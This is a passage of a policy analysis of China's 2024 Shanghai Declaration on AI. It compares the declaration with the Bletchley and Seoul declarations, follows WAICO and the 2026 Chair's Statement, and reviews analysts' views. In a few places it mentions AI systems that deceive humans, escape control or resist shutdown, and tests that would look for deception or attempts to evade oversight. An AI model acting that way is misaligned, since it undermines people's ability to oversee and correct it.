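| Principle | Illustrative score | Basis in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 1 | Independent development, national conditions, respect for local laws and values |
| Development | 1 | The first part, with its clauses on technology and infrastructure |
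| Openness | 0.5 | A "spirit of openness", but no call for open source |
| Rights | 0.5 | Privacy and public consultation, but no human rights |
| Safety | 1 | A third of the sentences |

The result is (1 + 1 + 0.5) − (0.5 + 1) = +1.0, which puts the declaration on the same side as the Initiative but half a point nearer to Bletchley and Seoul. That half point is fragile. Giving no credit for rights, because human rights are missing, would raise the score to +1.5, the same as the Initiative's, while giving only half a mark for sovereignty, a word the declaration never uses, would lower it to +0.5. The positive sign is more secure than the exact score, since only several changes in the same direction would make the score negative.

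The index does not distinguish between kinds of safety, which is the most important difference in this comparison. It counts both a clause about stolen personal data and a clause about models that escape human control as safety. If it counted only frontier safety, the Shanghai Declaration would score 0 for safety and its total would rise to +2.0.

The arithmetic can also give the same score to documents that differ on human rights. Three principles add to the score and two subtract from it, so the scale runs from −2 to +3, and a document with full marks for all five gets +1.0. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI has that score in the study, although Guey and colleagues describe UNESCO as anchored in human rights. On the illustrative scoring, the Shanghai Declaration would get the same score, even though it differs from the UNESCO recommendation on that subject.

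Some of the coding is also debatable. On a separate scale for closing the global divide in AI, the Bletchley Declaration gets 0 out of 2, even though it has a sentence on capacity-building for developing countries. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that others might score some cases differently and that they have not yet formally tested whether independent coders would agree. The index also does not measure how firm a commitment is. It is a reasonable way to see that the Chinese texts emphasise different things from the British and Korean ones, but it cannot show whether the texts conflict.

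### Rivals or complements?

Some evidence suggests that China's texts compete with the summits. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the 2023 Initiative as partly an attempt to offer "an alternative path to the US", and adds that China's participation at Bletchley was very uncertain beforehand. The hosts then left China out of the leaders' session in Seoul. The declaration those leaders adopted supports the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for AI developers created by the G7, which does not include China. Six weeks later, China hosted the conference that issued the Shanghai Declaration, which calls for a global mechanism centred on the UN. The Shanghai Declaration mentions neither Bletchley nor Seoul, although the Seoul Declaration explicitly builds on Bletchley.

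The Chinese complaint about exclusive clubs also had some substance. All ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration are rich. The Bletchley list is broader, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries on it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. This is a good argument for using the UN, but a weaker one for the Shanghai Declaration, which has no list of supporting governments.

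Cai, by contrast, considers China's position "largely consistent" with the Bletchley Declaration, especially on international cooperation. She sees opposition to ideological divisions and respect for each country's path of development as additional Chinese concerns. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and then presents the Shanghai Declaration as "likewise" in favour of safe development and cooperation. This comparison is correct, but so general that it would apply to almost any two declarations on AI.

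China's actions are better evidence for the complementary reading. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, took part in Seoul and signed in Paris while promoting its own texts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the presence of senior Chinese figures at forums such as Bletchley with helping to make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, and treats this as part of the background to China's own counterpart to the safety institutes.

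The Shanghai and Bletchley declarations are better read as complementary in content. No clause in the Shanghai Declaration contradicts the Bletchley Declaration, and a government could carry out both. Bletchley covers the frontier risks that Shanghai omits, and Shanghai has more on access to technology. But a country that relied on the Shanghai Declaration alone would have no commitment on the most severe risks.

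The competition is mainly over where governments make decisions and who takes part. If the UN is the "main channel", every state can take part. The summits and the network of safety institutes let a smaller group move faster and share technical work, and their hosts decide whom to invite. The Seoul Statement of Intent describes the planned network as "among key partners". Cooperation on AI testing was an aim in both Seoul and Shanghai, but the Seoul leaders had begun to build a network for it without China.

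## What followed the declaration, and how is China's effort judged?

In the two years after the declaration, China announced a capacity-building plan for developing countries, a thirteen-point action plan and an international organisation based in Shanghai. All three fit what the declaration calls for, but officials and analysts usually trace them to the 2023 Initiative or to the General Assembly's capacity-building resolution of July 2024.

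### Late 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All" at the UN's Summit of the Future. In December China formed a "Group of Friends" for AI capacity-building, an informal group of states that work together on the issue at the UN. Concordia AI found few public details about the group's plans. It presents both the action plan and the group as continuations of the July resolution, and covers the declaration separately as a product of WAIC.

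According to Basu, the group's eighty members are countries and UN entities, and China and Zambia chair it. Basu also credits it with tabling the July resolution, but China had not yet created the group then, so this probably means that some of its later members tabled the resolution.

Other events match particular clauses of the declaration. Its issuers promised "cooperation platforms", and in January 2025 China set up an AI centre in Shanghai for the BRICS countries. They also encouraged "self-discipline norms for the industry", and in December 2024 an industry association announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, had agreed to voluntary commitments in areas such as safety teams, testing and data security. Five more had joined by July 2025, though according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) the companies' disclosures about their safety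 practices were still "relatively generic". Neither Basu nor Concordia AI attributes any of this to the declaration, and the industry association could have written voluntary rules without it.

The 2025 Action Plan comes closest to being the declaration's successor. It came out at the same conference a year later, also in the conference's name, and it too supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance. It is more specific about safety than the declaration, in which the issuers agreed only to share "policies and practices" on testing. The plan proposes shared platforms for safety testing, with countries recognising each other's results so that developers would not have to repeat every test abroad. It also covers emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and more research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers.

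Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying out the plan. Neither its account nor Basu's connects the plan to the declaration, but Basu notes that the plan refers to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement from September 2024.

A third Shanghai text, the confusingly named "Shanghai Consensus", appeared in July 2025, the same week as the plan. It is a statement by individual scientists and experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. They warned that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control" and called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

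### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at WAIC 2025. The proposal initially contained little more than a tentative headquarters in Shanghai and three broad goals, on innovation, the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design the organisation. Xi took up the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025, and by June 2026 the government was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

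On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but summarises its aims in very general terms. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more practical functions: harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

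The founding members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the ministry counted 38.

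After signing a treaty, a government must usually complete its own approval procedure before it can join. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, cited the speed of ratification, less than four months after the signing, as proof of China's commitment. Russia followed with a government decree accepting the agreement, published on 18 November, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. The state broadcaster's Vesti (2026) adds that the Russian foreign ministry must now notify China.

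WAICO was not yet operating at that point. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to get it running and focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. His remarks, as reported by the business news outlet Yicai (2026), include no budget or opening date.

WAICO looks much like the "AI governance mechanism of a global scope" that the declaration advocates. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the most prominent foreign guest, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention the declaration, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the proposal as a response to calls from the Global South. The Initiative is also the more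 natural precursor, since it already supported discussions about an international institution.

WAICO fits less easily with the declaration's support for the UN as the main channel. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". Guterres's presence at the signing suggests he did not see it as a threat. Basu had expected WAICO to complement China's work at the UN, because members could agree on positions among themselves and then defend them together in New York or Geneva.

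### The Chair's Statement of 2026

WAIC 2026 ended with a fifteen-point chair's statement, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair's statement is normally the host's summary of a meeting, which the guests do not have to approve, so the title is more modest than "declaration". The statement cites the July 2024 resolution but not the Shanghai Declaration or the 2023 Initiative.

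| Subject | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Chair's Statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human supervision when using AI against AI risks | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Frontier models | No mention | Leading companies should add "necessary guardrails" and ensure safe deployment |
| AI agents | No mention | Clear limits on what they may decide; tracing of their behaviour |
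| Critical infrastructure | No mention | Threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport |
| Emergencies | No mention | Worldwide mechanisms for crisis management |
| Chemical or biological weapons | No mention | No mention |
| Disinformation | "Jointly combat" it | No mention |
| Public consultation | Consultations and surveys | No mention |
| Open source | A general "spirit of openness" | A "vital" path, to follow responsibly |
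| Employment | "Closely watch and mitigate" the effects | Assess the effects; protect workers' rights and dignity |
| AI's own energy use | No mention | Monitor it; build computing centres near new energy sources |
| United Nations | "Main channel" | "Central role" |

The Chair's Statement restores the unqualified rule on human control that China had published in 2023 and left out of the declaration. It also says that "global leading AI enterprises", the companies that build frontier models, should develop their technology with prudence. This covers American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. The point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, reflects how much the technology had changed since 2024.

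The Chair's Statement is more specific about risk than the declaration, but it commits its issuers to less. The declaration repeatedly uses "we will" and "we agree", whereas the statement uses neither phrase and presents nearly everything as something "we should" do. It does not define a guardrail or name anyone who would check whether a company has one. It also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which governments had discussed at Seoul two years earlier, so it only partly closes the gap between the Chinese texts and the summit declarations.

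### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

Xi gave the opening speech at WAIC in 2026, his first in-person appearance there. Foreign analysts paid particular attention to his warning about "loss of control", and DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects short comments from five of them.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls it Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. In January he had used similar language about future technologies in general at a closed Politburo session. Xi's word, *shikong* (失控), is narrower than *kekong* (可控), the familiar term for "controllable", which can also refer to a preference for Chinese-made technology. Arcesati thinks *shikong* most likely means that AI systems themselves might go wrong.

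She is not convinced that Xi shares the worries of AI safety researchers abroad about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Xi did distinguish "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean that he was thinking of flaws in the models as well as harm from their use. But a day earlier, the party's main theoretical journal had published an essay in which human control also covers the preservation of human judgement and power. An official could hold that view out of concern that people are handing too many decisions to machines, without supposing that a machine might resist being switched off.

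Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses on how prominent safety was in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end or in passing, but this time Xi gave it prominence and asked for an early-warning system. He had also spoken about AI safety at some length at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, the dangers of the most powerful systems seemed remote to officials in Beijing. Now that these models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to address other countries' concerns.

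The two readings can both be true, because Arcesati is trying to establish what Chinese leaders believe, while Lu is more interested in what they gain by saying it. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. The Chair's Statement is slight evidence of concern about frontier models, because it calls for guardrails on them. But the threats it describes are to power grids, banks and transport, and ordinary concern about cyberattacks would explain those equally well.

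New rules would be better evidence of what Xi meant. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. In 2024, developers of public chatbots already had to give regulators access before release, but according to Concordia AI, the process mainly checked for forbidden content, discrimination and commercial violations. New tests would support the stronger interpretation of Xi's words if they also looked for deception or attempts to evade oversight.

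### An open framework or a Chinese one?

Of the scholars and analysts discussed here, only Cai writes about the declaration. Basu, Schaefer, Arcesati and Lu judge later Chinese diplomacy without mentioning it, so their criticisms apply to the declaration only where its wording resembles what they describe.

Cai praised the declaration in September 2024 for having no "membership", but she also wrote that China "has long lagged behind in international mechanism-building". She said its proposals were hard to carry out because it lacked platforms and because of "ideological biases", presumably those of other countries. WAICO is such a platform, but to get it China gave up the feature Cai had praised. WAICO has members, and only states can sign its founding agreement, although the Chair's Statement promises that it will be open to all countries.

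Basu takes a much darker view, arguing in a May 2026 essay that China approaches AI governance as a way of "entrenching state control" and wants the rest of the world to adopt the same norms. Much of Basu's evidence is an analogy with the internet. China built a censored network at home and sold telecommunications equipment and facial recognition systems abroad, and information controls have since spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia. Basu concedes that domestic politics explains most of that spread. The analogy therefore shows that such norms can spread between countries, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese diplomacy spreads them.

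The declaration's clauses on disinformation and local values fit this reading, but its promise of public consultation does not. The 2026 statement drops that promise, so it fits Basu's argument better.

Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed "the new institutional architecture proposed by Beijing". This was out of date within two months. Most of WAICO's founding members are developing countries, including large ones such as Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia.

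The broader claim, that the Global South had not accepted China's norms wholesale, has held up better. Governments gave mostly practical reasons for joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry spoke of "digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026) gives almost the same reasons for Cambodia. Neither account includes an endorsement of state control over information. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Brazil had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration before it joined WAICO, which supports Basu's own observation that developing countries prefer to deal with several powers at once.

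Governments seem somewhat cautious too. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the capacity-building resolution, but only 38 have signed the WAICO agreement. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended WAIC 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of the governments present probably left without signing. Some may just need more time, as the eight signatures at the end of July indicate.

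Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks critics in Washington misjudge the audience. China's offer to protect countries from exclusion matters most to those without leading AI companies, which is nearly all of them. The United States has also made the offer look better by withdrawing from bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet. But Costigan doubts China would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political interests. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

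Schaefer considers WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She writes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations have not been especially successful, but that this offer is "more attractive than most" because many countries cannot afford the best American models and had no part in designing the existing institutions. She wants to see "a broader range of countries" sign before she believes that WAICO is making progress. The range has since widened slightly to include Viet Nam, which has territorial disputes with China, and Georgia, which has applied to join the EU. But the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July did not include the United States, Britain or any EU member.
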